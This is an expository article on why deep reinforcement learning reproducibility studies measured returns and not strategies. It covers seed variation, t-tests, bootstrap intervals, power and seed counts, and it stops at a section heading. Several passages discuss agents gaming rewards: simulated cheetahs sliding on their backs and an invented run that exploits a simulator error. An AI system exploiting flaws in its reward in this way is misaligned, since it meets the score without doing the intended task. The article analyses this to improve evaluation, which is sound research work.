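# Why studies of deep reinforcement learning reproducibility measured returns and not strategies

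## Training runs, seeds, returns and strategies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Researchers have used the method to build programs that play Go and Atari games and to make simulated robots walk. The results are hard to repeat because two training runs of the same agent on the same task can end very differently, even when only the random numbers used in training differ. Between 2017 and 2021, several research groups studied this variation and proposed ways to compare algorithms despite it. They recorded it almost entirely as scores, which measure how much reward an agent collected but not what it did to collect it.

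### States, actions, rewards and returns

François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018) set out the standard framework in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At each discrete time step $t$, the agent observes the state of its environment, $s_t$, which for a simulated robot is a list of joint angles and velocities. The agent takes an action $a_t$, such as applying a set of torques to the joints. It then receives a reward $r_t$, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. The task's designer writes the formula for the reward, called the reward function, in advance. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, $\pi$, which either names one action for each state or gives each possible action a probability. The weights of a neural network determine the policy, so the agent learns by adjusting those weights.

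One attempt at the task, from a starting state to an end, is an episode. The return of an episode that lasts $T$ steps is the sum of its rewards:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its size. Algorithms usually train to find the policy with the highest expected return, calculated as the sum of these discounted rewards. However, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers mostly report returns with $\gamma = 1$, which is the plain total of the rewards.

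### The tasks

Four simulated bodies turn up again and again in this literature. They move in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and most researchers reached them through OpenAI Gym, a library of ready-made tasks that continues today as Gymnasium. The current rewards, from Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, Gymnasium's *Hopper*, Gymnasium's *Swimmer* and Gymnasium's *Humanoid*, are these ("effort" is the sum of the squared control signals):

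| Task | Body | Reward at each step | End of episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Flat, two-legged runner with six motors | Forward speed − 0.1 × effort | 1,000 steps |
| Hopper | Single leg with three motors | 1 for staying upright + forward speed − 0.001 × effort | A fall, or 1,000 steps |
| Swimmer | Chain of three links in a fluid, two motors | Forward speed of the front tip − 0.0001 × effort | 1,000 steps |
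| Humanoid | Human-like body with 17 motors | 5 for staying upright + 1.25 × forward speed − 0.1 × effort − a small penalty for hard contacts | A fall, or 1,000 steps |

The HalfCheetah reward has no term for posture, and falling doesn't end the episode. A cheetah that lands on its back can therefore keep earning reward as long as it moves to the right. Its return is roughly 1,000 times its average speed in metres per second, minus a penalty for effort.

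In Hopper and Humanoid, an agent can earn a large return just from the bonus for staying upright. A Hopper that stands still for a whole episode collects about 1,000, and a motionless Humanoid collects nearly 5,000. Walking at one metre per second would add only 1,250 to the Humanoid's return, minus the penalty for the extra effort.

These details have changed over the years. In version 4 of Humanoid, for instance, a bug kept the contact penalty at zero, and before version 5 both Hopper and Humanoid gave the upright bonus even on steps when the body had fallen. The 2017 papers used much earlier versions, so their scores are not strictly comparable with today's.

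The other common benchmark is a set of games for the Atari 2600 console, which researchers run through a platform called the Arcade Learning Environment. The agent usually sees the screen and earns reward when the game score rises. In Breakout, for example, it moves a paddle to bounce a ball against rows of bricks. Since a good score in one game can be a hopeless one in another, researchers put each score on a common scale:

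$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random player's score}}{\text{human's score} - \text{random player's score}}$$

A random player thus gets 0 and an average human gets 1.

### The algorithms

An algorithm can learn a policy directly, or it can learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. On-policy algorithms learn only from what the current policy has just done. Off-policy algorithms can also reuse older experience. Six names recur:

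- DQN (deep Q-network) estimates $Q$ for each of a few separate actions, such as joystick moves, and picks the highest. It is off-policy and made its name on Atari.
- TRPO (trust region policy optimization) is on-policy and limits how far any one update can move the policy.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a simpler relative of TRPO that replaces the strict limit with a penalty or a cut-off.
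- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is off-policy and learns $Q$ together with a policy that gives one definite action per state, which suits motors.
- TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) adds a second estimate of $Q$ to DDPG and uses the lower of the two, because DDPG tends to overestimate.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) is off-policy and maximises the return plus the randomness of the policy, so that the agent keeps trying different actions.

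### How a run becomes one number

A run is one complete training of an agent from scratch, and it is the unit that researchers count when they compare results. To score run $n$, they let the agent play $E$ episodes and average the returns. To score the algorithm, they average over $N$ runs:

$$x_n = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} G_{n,e}, \qquad \bar{x} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_n$$

Studies measured returns in slightly different ways. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, averaged the returns from the last 100 episodes of each run, then averaged the results of five runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, tested the agent at intervals during training, ten episodes at a time, and averaged the last ten tests. Agarwal and colleagues ran 100 episodes after training had finished. Some researchers had instead reported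 the highest return an agent ever reached. Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, considered this maximum highly biased, because one outlying trial can inflate it, and preferred the average.

Averaging over episodes evens out luck within a single trained agent, such as an awkward starting position, while averaging over runs combines agents that learned separately and may have learned different things. The 100,000 steps of movement in one hundred HalfCheetah episodes are summarized by the single number $x_n$. The values of $x_n$ from many runs of one algorithm on one task form its return distribution.

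### What the seed changes

Computers produce "random" numbers with a formula that needs a starting value, the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence every time, and a different seed gives an unrelated one. Changing the seed alone therefore gives a new run of the same algorithm. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, traced where the random numbers enter a DQN run:

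- They set the initial weights of the network.
- They drive exploration. Early in training DQN acts entirely at random, and the share of random actions then falls to a tenth or less.
- They select which stored experiences the network learns from at each update.
- They vary the start of an episode. In Atari the agent does nothing for a random number of steps; in HalfCheetah the simulator slightly shifts the body's initial position and velocity.
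- They can enter the game itself. Newer versions of the Atari platform repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent has just chosen.

Small differences can grow large because an agent learns from the experience its own behaviour produces. If two agents differ in a few early moves, they see different states, learn different things and act even more differently. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a cascading effect, and argue that it makes deep reinforcement learning especially sensitive to chance.

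Two training runs with the same seed can still differ. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into parts and works on them at the same time, and the order in which it combines the parts can vary. The order can change the result because computers round. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the documentation of the deep learning library PyTorch, describes another cause. Nvidia's cuDNN routines can time several methods for the same calculation and keep the fastest, and noise in the timing may lead to a different choice on the same machine. Once a rounding difference changes a single action, the agent can encounter different states and learn from different data, which can make the runs diverge further.

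Programmers can suppress most of this, though training usually runs slower as a result. Nagarajan and colleagues gave each source of randomness its own seed, switched on deterministic GPU operations, and got networks with identical weights from separate runs. The weights matched only while the hardware and software stayed the same. A different model of GPU can still change the outcome, a limit that *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) also lists. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish a run from a seed because two runs with the same seed may not match.

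### Strategies, exploits and local optima

A strategy is the kind of behaviour a trained agent shows, such as running on its feet or sliding on its back, regardless of its score. Many different sequences of actions can add up to the same return. In a small task from *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies* (2026), the agent picks a number between −1 and 1, and the reward is equally high at −0.5 (a left turn) and +0.5 (a right turn). An agent that has learned only to turn right can therefore still earn a high return.

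The same thing can happen with a running body. The six HalfCheetah runs in this table are fictitious:

| Run | Return | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,800 | Runs on its feet |
| 2 | 4,750 | Slides on its back |
| 3 | 2,100 | Runs on its feet, slowly |
| 4 | 4,820 | Runs on its feet |
| 5 | 2,150 | Slides on its back, slowly |
| 6 | 7,900 | Jams a foot into the floor, and an error in the simulator throws it forward |

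Runs 1 and 2 have almost the same return but use different strategies. Run 3 uses the same strategy as run 1, and their returns differ by 2,700. Someone who saw only the returns might sort runs 1 to 5 into a good group and a poor group, and each group would contain both runners and sliders. The average return of all six runs is 4,420, which is not close to the return of any run that uses the simulator error.

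An exploit is a strategy that earns reward through an unintended flaw in the reward, the simulator or the scoring. Run 6 is an exploit run, meaning that its final strategy is an exploit. The sliders are harder to classify. The stated goal in Gymnasium is to make the cheetah run forward as fast as possible. Sliding is not running, but the reward depends only on speed and effort. Classifying the sliders requires knowing what the designer wanted, which cannot be learned from a return.

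A local optimum is a strategy that small changes cannot improve, although a better one exists. Learning algorithms mostly make small changes, so they can get stuck at one. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a Hopper that merely survives to the end of the episode. Standing still earns about 1,000. If the agent tries a clumsy hop, moving at one metre per second and falling after 100 steps, it earns about 200. Hopping therefore looks worse than standing still, even though a skilled hopper would earn far more than 1,000. Their other example is a Swimmer that curls up and flails without properly swimming.

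A strategy can be a local optimum without exploiting any flaw, and the standing Hopper is arguably an example. An exploit can also be the highest-scoring strategy that a task allows, and then it is not a local optimum in this sense.

### The papers of 2017 to 2021

Research on motor control long lacked a common set of tests. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, released a suite of tasks along with reference versions of several algorithms. Shared tests made it easy to publish a table in which a new algorithm beat an old one, and the question became whether to believe such tables. Most of the papers that followed asked, in one form or another, whether algorithm A really beats algorithm B:

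- August 2017: Islam and colleagues studied TRPO and DDPG on HalfCheetah and Hopper. They asked, among other things, whether a researcher could make a baseline look worse just by varying the seeds, and split ten runs into two groups of five to find out.
- September 2017: Henderson and colleagues, a team that overlapped with the first, widened the study to more algorithms, tasks and published code. They asked how to tell whether a reported improvement is meaningful. The same year Machado and colleagues reviewed how researchers evaluate agents on Atari.
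- June 2018: Colas and colleagues turned the comparison into a textbook statistical test of whether two algorithms have the same mean performance, and asked how many runs it needs.
- September 2018: Nagarajan and colleagues asked something slightly different, namely how much each source of randomness contributes to the spread of scores. They still measured the effect in game points.
- September 2019: *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* took the subject to physical robots.
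- August 2021: Agarwal and colleagues asked how to compare algorithms across a whole suite of tasks when each task has only three to ten runs, and recommended, among other tools, the interquartile mean, an average of the middle half of the scores.

*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines variation in PPO and SAC on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 runs per task. Like earlier work, it measures performance.

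## Choosing the number of seeds and testing for a difference

Comparing an algorithm with itself easily shows how much the seed matters. If two sets of runs differ only in their seeds, any gap between their average returns is due to chance. The size of that gap gives a rough idea of how far apart the average returns of two different algorithms must be before the difference can be attributed to the algorithms.

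### One algorithm, two different curves

Islam and colleagues tested whether random seeds alone could make results differ, because several known codebases contained routines that searched for the best seed. A researcher could use such a routine to make a new method look better, or a baseline look worse, without changing either algorithm. They tuned TRPO, trained it ten times on HalfCheetah with only the seed changed, split the ten runs at random into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves, which plot average return against training time, differed clearly. A t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The same procedure on Hopper gave t = 2.22 and p = 0.18.

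The t-statistic is the gap between two averages divided by the uncertainty in that gap. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance if both groups have the same true average. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05. By that standard, two groups of runs of the same algorithm (TRPO) on the same task (HalfCheetah) differed significantly.

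Henderson and colleagues included the split in their larger study a month later. Their t and p match the earlier ones to four decimal places, so the two papers almost certainly report the same experiment. Both papers describe these values as an average of t-tests over the whole of training, not as a test of the final returns. In a single test of five runs against five, t = −9.09 would give a p of about 0.00002. One split also can't show how often such a gap occurs. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and about six of them would look significant on average in a test with a 5% false positive rate. Still, the experiment shows that an average of five runs can be badly misleading, and studies normally used five runs or fewer.

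Henderson and colleagues criticised papers that reported only the best few of a larger number of runs, or averaged fewer than five. Their own results show why no single number of seeds suits every case. With five runs each, the 95% confidence interval for the mean return ran from 2,854 to 3,076 for TRPO on Hopper, but from 3,664 to 6,574 for DDPG on HalfCheetah. They declined to recommend a fixed number and suggested a calculation instead. Islam and colleagues advised using more than five runs and left the exact number to later work.

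### Welch's t-test

The following year, Colas and colleagues modelled an algorithm's final return as a random variable with a true mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures the spread of returns around the mean. Each run gives one value of this variable. Researchers cannot observe $\mu$ directly, so they compare two algorithms by taking a sample of runs from each and judging whether the gap between the average returns is too large to attribute to chance. They start from the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that both algorithms have the same true mean.

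An ordinary t-test assumes that the two algorithms' returns are equally spread out, which rarely holds for a pair such as DDPG and TRPO. Welch's version drops that assumption:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1^2}{N_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{N_2}}}, \qquad \nu \approx \frac{\left(\dfrac{s_1^2}{N_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{N_2}\right)^2}{\dfrac{s_1^4}{N_1^2(N_1-1)} + \dfrac{s_2^4}{N_2^2(N_2-1)}}$$

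Here $\bar{x}$ is the average return of a sample, $s$ its standard deviation and $N$ its number of runs. The denominator of $t$ is the standard error of the difference, which is roughly how far the measured difference typically is from the true one. It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many runs. The degrees of freedom, $\nu$, determine how large $t$ must be for the difference to count as significant. With few runs, $\nu$ is small and this threshold is higher, because the estimates of $s$ are unreliable.

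Colas and colleagues applied the test to two variants of DDPG on HalfCheetah. One explores by adding noise to the agent's actions, the other by adding noise to the weights of its network. Five runs of each gave these figures:

| Variant | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on actions | 3,523 | 1,341 |
| Noise on weights | 4,905 | 990 |

The gap between the two variants' mean returns is 1,382, with a standard error of $\sqrt{1341^2/5 + 990^2/5} \approx 745$, so $t \approx 1.85$. With $\nu \approx 7.4$ degrees of freedom, the threshold for a two-sided test at the 5% level is about 2.34. The p-value is about 0.1, so the gap is not significant even though it equals 39% of the weaker variant's return.

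The test also assumes that the runs are independent, which is reasonable, and that their returns roughly follow a bell curve, which is often unrealistic.

### The bootstrap interval

The bootstrap avoids the bell-curve assumption by using the observed returns as a stand-in for all the returns the algorithm could produce. For five runs of each algorithm, it works like this:

1. Draw five returns at random from the first algorithm's five, allowing repeats, and do the same for the second.
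2. Average each set and subtract one average from the other.
3. Repeat this a thousand times or more.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the differences. What remains is a 95% confidence interval for the true difference.

The researcher calls the difference significant if the bootstrap interval excludes zero. For the two DDPG variants, the interval ran from 795 to 2,692, so the difference was significant under the bootstrap but not under Welch's test on the same ten runs.

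The bootstrap deserves less trust here because five returns may miss the extremes of the distribution, and resampling cannot add values that were never observed. Bootstrap intervals from small samples therefore tend to be too narrow.

### DDPG "beats" itself

Colas and colleagues open their paper by comparing two algorithms, which they describe as famous and call Algo1 and Algo2, on HalfCheetah. With five seeds each, Algo1 looks better. Welch's test gives p = 0.031 and the bootstrap interval for the difference runs from 259 to 1,564, so the difference is significant by both tests.

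Algo1 and Algo2 are the same program, the standard DDPG from OpenAI's published code, so the result is a false positive, or type I error. A test at the 5% level should produce a false positive in about 5% of comparisons between identical algorithms, so a single case doesn't show that the test is faulty.

"How Many Random Seeds?" estimated how often false positives occur by taking 42 final returns from one DDPG variant, drawing two groups of $N$ from them at random, and testing for a difference. It repeated this 1,000 times for each $N$ from 2 to 21. Both groups came from the same algorithm, so every significant result was a false positive. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test produced false positives about 10% of the time, twice the nominal 5%, and Welch's test produced them somewhat more than 5% of the time. This is stronger evidence than the split of ten TRPO runs because it estimates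 a rate, though only for one algorithm on one task.

The risk of a false positive also grows with the number of comparisons. A paper that makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good algorithms, each tested at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons.

### Statistical power

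A test can also miss a difference that exists. Its statistical power is the probability that it detects such a difference, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%. Power depends on the size of the true difference, the spread of the returns, the significance level and the number of runs.

Colas and colleagues assumed that the true difference between the two DDPG variants was the 1,382 they had measured and that the measured standard deviations were correct. Under these assumptions, the test would miss the difference 51% of the time with five seeds per variant and 19% of the time with ten.

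The test here is one-sided, meaning it checks for a difference in one direction only, and at this sample size it requires a $t$ of about 1.88. A true difference of 1,382 produces values of $t$ scattered around 1.85, so about half fall short, consistent with the 51%. With ten seeds each, the standard error drops to 527, the typical $t$ rises to 2.6 and the threshold falls to 1.74, so most experiments detect the difference.

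They then ran ten seeds of each variant. The averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 732 to 2,612. They reported p = 0.0037 for Welch's test, but their published averages and standard deviations give a two-sided p nearer 0.011, which is also significant. The difference was probably real, and the five-seed experiment was too small to establish it.

This kind of planning relies on standard deviations from a small pilot study, and small samples tend to underestimate them. Colas and colleagues calculated how much this can matter. Detecting a true difference of 0.9 standard deviations with 80% power takes 17 seeds per algorithm, but a researcher whose five-run pilot underestimated the standard deviation by 40%, which is unlucky but plausible, would choose seven. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, more runs afterwards than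 the calculation prescribes, a significance level stricter than 0.05, and Welch's test rather than the bootstrap. Following all of this advice would take most researchers much more computation, since the pilot alone would need four times as many runs as most of the field was using for the whole experiment.

### Seeds needed for each size of difference

A year later, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, put six tests through the same kind of trial on a larger scale. Besides the ordinary t-test, Welch's test and the bootstrap, they included three others:

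- The Mann–Whitney test ranks all the returns together and checks whether one algorithm's runs tend to rank higher.
- The ranked t-test replaces each return with its rank and then runs a t-test.
- The permutation test shuffles the labels saying which algorithm produced each return, and counts how often shuffling produces a gap as large as the real one.

They left out the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Henderson and colleagues had used, because it compares whole distributions and not their centres.

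The study compared statistical tests on artificial returns drawn from a bell curve, a skewed curve and a curve with two peaks, and on real returns from training SAC and TD3 192 times each on HalfCheetah. To measure false positives, it gave both algorithms' returns the same centre and counted how often each test still found a difference. To measure power, it shifted one distribution by a known amount and counted how often each test detected the difference.

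They expressed that amount as a relative effect size, $\epsilon = |\mu_1 - \mu_2|/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the pooled standard deviation of the two algorithms. This puts every task on one scale. If returns on some task have a standard deviation of 1,000, then $\epsilon = 0.5$ is a difference of 500 points. These are their results for Welch's test:

| Relative effect size | Seeds per algorithm | Power, bell-shaped returns | Power, two-peaked returns |
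|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 8.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 34.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 94.0% | 93.7% |
| 1 | 5 | 26.9% | 23.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 55.3% | 53.9% |
| 1 | 20 | 86.2% | 87.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 37.0% | 29.6% |
| 2 | 5 | 77.1% | 77.6% |
| 2 | 10 | 98.8% | 99.4% |

From this they derive a rule of thumb that 80% power takes about 100 seeds per algorithm for an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, about 20 for an effect of 1, and 5 to 10 for an effect of 2. The figure of 100 is somewhat high, since 50 seeds already give close to 70% power. With five seeds, the typical number, an experiment would miss an effect of 0.5 more than nine times out of ten.

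Results with real algorithms were similar. SAC's mean return on HalfCheetah was 0.93 standard deviations above TD3's, a relatively large gap, and detecting it with 80% power required 10 to 15 seeds per algorithm.

Some tests are unsafe with few runs. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap below 50 seeds, up from 20 in their earlier paper, and against the permutation test below 10. Rank tests have the opposite problem. With three runs per algorithm, the Mann–Whitney test had zero power, because there are only 20 ways to assign six ranks to two groups of three, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which used three training seeds per method, every run of the new method beat every run of the old one, and the test still gave p = 0.10.

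### What the tests do with two peaks

Colas and colleagues noted that the histogram of the 42 DDPG returns in the 2018 paper seemed bimodal, with one group of runs scoring higher than the other. They suggested this might be why Welch's test produced slightly too many false positives, treating the two peaks as a violation of the test's assumptions. They didn't report which runs were in which group, or what the agents in either group were doing.

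The 2019 paper took the same approach further. Its artificial two-peaked returns were an even mixture of two bell curves, so each run had a 50% chance of coming from either curve. As the table shows, this barely affected the power of Welch's test. The false positive rate rose slightly above 5% with fewer than ten seeds, then settled down with more. This is because the test compares averages, and averages of a moderate number of runs roughly follow a bell curve even when the individual runs don't.

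The rank tests did worse. When Colas and colleagues compared two bimodal distributions, one with twice the spread of the other, the Mann–Whitney test and the ranked t-test gave false positives more than 10% of the time at every sample size. Both tests assume that the two distributions have the same shape and spread. So following the standard advice to switch to a rank test when data aren't bell-shaped can lead to more false positives.

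This is a useful study of error rates, and it largely dispels the suspicion that two-peaked returns would make Welch's test unreliable. It couldn't reveal anything about behaviour, though, because the two-peaked returns were generated by a formula and not by agents. The paper also uses 384 real runs of SAC and TD3, but compares them only by their means and medians. It lists other criteria that it had no space for, such as lower variance or a higher minimum, but these are also properties of scores. Neither paper followed Henderson and colleagues' advice to show the learned policy in action alongside the returns.

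The 2019 paper simulated an improvement by moving the whole two-peaked distribution upwards, so that both groups improved equally. It did not simulate the case where a better algorithm sends more of its runs to the upper group. Suppose half of an algorithm's runs score around 2,000 and half around 5,000, for an average of 3,500. One modification adds 600 points to every run. Another leaves the scores within each group unchanged but raises the share of runs in the upper group from 50% to 70%. Both bring the average to 4,100. In a test of means, both count as a 600-point difference, even though the first modification improves every run and the second changes how many runs end up in the upper group.

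Returns often depart from a bell curve. In the 100-run experiments of *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, only about 32% of the return distributions were compatible with a bell curve under a standard test of normality. Some of the rest were skewed and some had two peaks. In a task where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, 30% of PPO's runs failed, and their returns formed a separate group near zero.

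### Why one exploit run cannot make a difference significant

An even split between two groups is also the easy case. If an exploit is hard to find, perhaps only one run in a set will find it. Even if that run scores far above the others, a test for differences can't detect it, as a few lines of algebra show.

Measure every return relative to the baseline algorithm, and suppose that $N-1$ runs of a new algorithm score exactly 0, the same as the baseline, while one exploit run scores $d$. The mean is

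$$\bar{x} = \frac{d}{N}$$

The exploit run lies $d - d/N$ above the mean, and the other $N-1$ runs lie $d/N$ below it. The sample variance is therefore

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\left[\left(d - \frac{d}{N}\right)^2 + (N-1)\left(\frac{d}{N}\right)^2\right] = \frac{d^2}{N}$$

The standard error of the mean is $s/\sqrt{N}$, which is also $d/N$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$t = \frac{d/N}{d/N} = 1$$

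The exploit run's score cancels out, so $t$ is 1 whether that run is 500 points above the rest or five million. With ten runs, the threshold for significance is 2.26, and $t = 1$ corresponds to p = 0.34. More seeds don't help if there is still only one exploit run, because the threshold never falls below 1.96. If the baseline's own returns vary, as they always do in practice, the standard error grows and the exploit run has even less effect on $t$.

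With $k$ exploit runs out of $N$, the same steps lead to

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{k(N-1)}{N-k}}$$

For ten runs, this gives 1.5 with two exploit runs, 1.96 with three and 2.45 with four. For any $N$ of five or more, at least four exploit runs are needed to reach significance at the two-sided 5% level.

The other tests have the same problem. In the Mann–Whitney test, a run that scores five million gets the same top rank as if it had beaten the next run by one point. In a bootstrap of ten runs, each resample has a 35% chance of leaving out the exploit run ($0.9^{10}$). Far more than 2.5% of the resampled differences are then exactly zero, so the interval includes zero however high the exploit run scores.

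A single extreme run can even hide a real improvement. In this invented example, each algorithm has ten runs, and the spread is given for the runs that don't use the exploit:

| | Baseline | New algorithm, no exploit | New algorithm, one exploit run at 14,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 4,000 | 4,500 | 5,500 |
| Standard deviation of the ordinary runs | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| $t$ against the baseline | – | 3.7 | 1.5 |

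The exploit run widens the gap between the averages from 500 to 1,500. The difference is no longer significant, though, because the run also raises the standard error from 134 to about 1,000.

This is mostly a good thing for someone who wants to know which algorithm is better on average, since one unusual run shouldn't decide the comparison. But it means that a non-significant result doesn't show that all the runs behaved alike. In this example, the standard deviation is more than ten times as large as before, a warning sign that a researcher who reads only the p-value will miss.

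### How many seeds researchers use now

Practice changed slowly after these papers. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) counted the runs in deep reinforcement learning papers from the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning. Of the 18 papers that used MuJoCo tasks, 11 had three to five runs and only three had more than ten.

Estimates of how many seeds are needed have gone up. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, quick tasks, so they knew the true averages almost exactly. They then drew small samples from these runs and checked how often 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true values. When they combined the tasks with equal weights, the intervals were unreliable until each pairing of algorithm and task had between 50 and 100 seeds. Identifying the best algorithm could take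 hundreds or thousands. They conclude that rigorous benchmarking often requires too much computation, and that researchers should spend more effort on experiments that examine how an algorithm works. Their figures apply to ranking algorithms across many tasks, which is harder than comparing two algorithms on one.

More seeds are also needed when some outcomes are rare. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a small navigation task, PuddleWorld, in which about 5% of DQN runs score disastrously. A set of ten runs has roughly a 60% chance of including none of these ($0.95^{10}$), which would make DQN look both better and more dependable than it is. In this example, 30 runs were enough for an accurate average. The same calculation applies to rare runs that score too well.

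Mathieu and colleagues try to save runs by not fixing the number in advance. They train each algorithm five times, test whether the evidence is sufficient, and add five more runs if it isn't, up to a limit. Repeated testing would otherwise raise the false positive rate, because each test is another chance to find a difference that isn't real, so they adjust the thresholds to compensate. On HalfCheetah, five runs of each algorithm were enough to distinguish SAC from PPO. On Hopper, it took ten runs of SAC to distinguish it from DDPG and TRPO, and the test found no difference between SAC and PPO after 30.

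Two papers show what can go wrong with three seeds. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, three runs on each of two tasks happened to agree closely and produced a narrow confidence interval, which 17 further runs contradicted. The paper's main results use ten seeds. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to invent learning algorithms, tested one of its programs on MountainCar, where a run either reaches the goal and scores about −130 or fails and scores exactly −200. Three seeds gave an average of −178.6 because two of them had failed. Ten seeds gave −144.9, with eight successes. If the true failure rate is 20%, about one in ten sets of three seeds will contain two or more failures. The paper also reports how many runs reached the goal, which is more informative than either average.

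Training a language model with reinforcement learning costs much more than training a simulated cheetah, and seed counts are lower still. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), a November 2026 paper on training language-model agents, bases each of its main results on one run with seed 0 and uses two seeds in some additional experiments. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calculates what such results would need. The number of seeds for each of the two methods under comparison is

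$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. The constants $z_\alpha = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.84$ correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. Verma measured a $\sigma$ of about 5 percentage points, which gives:

| Improvement to detect | Seeds per method |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 16 |
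| 3 points | about 44 |
| 2 points | about 99 |

This agrees reasonably well with the 2019 simulations by Colas and colleagues, in which 20 seeds gave 86% power to detect an effect of one standard deviation, equivalent to a 5-point improvement here. Because $\Delta$ is squared, halving the improvement quadruples the number of seeds needed, and many published improvements are only about 2 points. Halving $\sigma$ cuts the number of seeds to a quarter. In one of Verma's comparisons, a version of the model with 4-bit weights varied about a third as much between seeds, so the number needed fell from 56 to about seven.

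The value of $\sigma$ differs between projects, but other estimates are similar. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) studied a 35-billion-parameter model under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers instead of rewards. It estimates that about 11 seeds are needed to detect its largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. Changing the seed affected scores more than any change to the data or training recipe that the study tested. Yet the language and length of the model's reasoning hardly varied across the same three runs, so scores can vary widely without every aspect of behaviour varying as much.

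All these calculations give the number of seeds needed to detect a shift in the average, which may be too few to find a rare strategy. If one run in 20 ended in an exploit, a set of 16 runs would contain no exploit 44% of the time, and would contain the four exploit runs needed for significance less than 1% of the time.

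## How combined scores treat a rare high-scoring run

A t-test compares two algorithms on a single task, but researchers usually test a new algorithm on a suite of tasks, such as 26 or 55 Atari games, and combine the scores into one figure. Agarwal and colleagues showed that the usual combined figures were unreliable and proposed replacements that are now common. Most of the replacements are designed to limit the influence of extreme scores, so a rare run that scores far above the rest has little or no effect on them.

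### Three to ten runs per task

In a benchmark suite, each extra run must be repeated on every task. Five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time under the standard protocol. Agarwal and colleagues therefore accepted the usual three to ten runs per task.

Agarwal and colleagues' case study used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that gives the agent only 100,000 steps per game, or two to three hours of play. They trained five algorithms, all built on an improved version of DQN called Rainbow, 100 times on every game. Earlier papers had mostly used three or five runs. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 to see what a paper with only that many runs might have reported.

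The usual summary on this benchmark was a median: average the runs within each game, then take the middle of the 26 averages. It turned out to depend heavily on which runs happened to be in the set:

- Published medians ranked an algorithm called OTR above another called DER. The larger experiment suggests that DER may be the better one.
- With five runs per game, the 95% interval for the lead of SPR, a newer algorithm, over one called DrQ ran from −0.09 to 0.18, on a scale where an average human scores 1. Even the sign of the difference was uncertain.
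- The median is also biased when runs are few. For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of its average lead over DrQ.
- Narrowing the interval to a useful width took 50 to 100 runs per game.

Differences in scoring rules added to the confusion. The paper that introduced CURL, another of the five, reported the best of ten evaluations made during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result.

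### The combined measures

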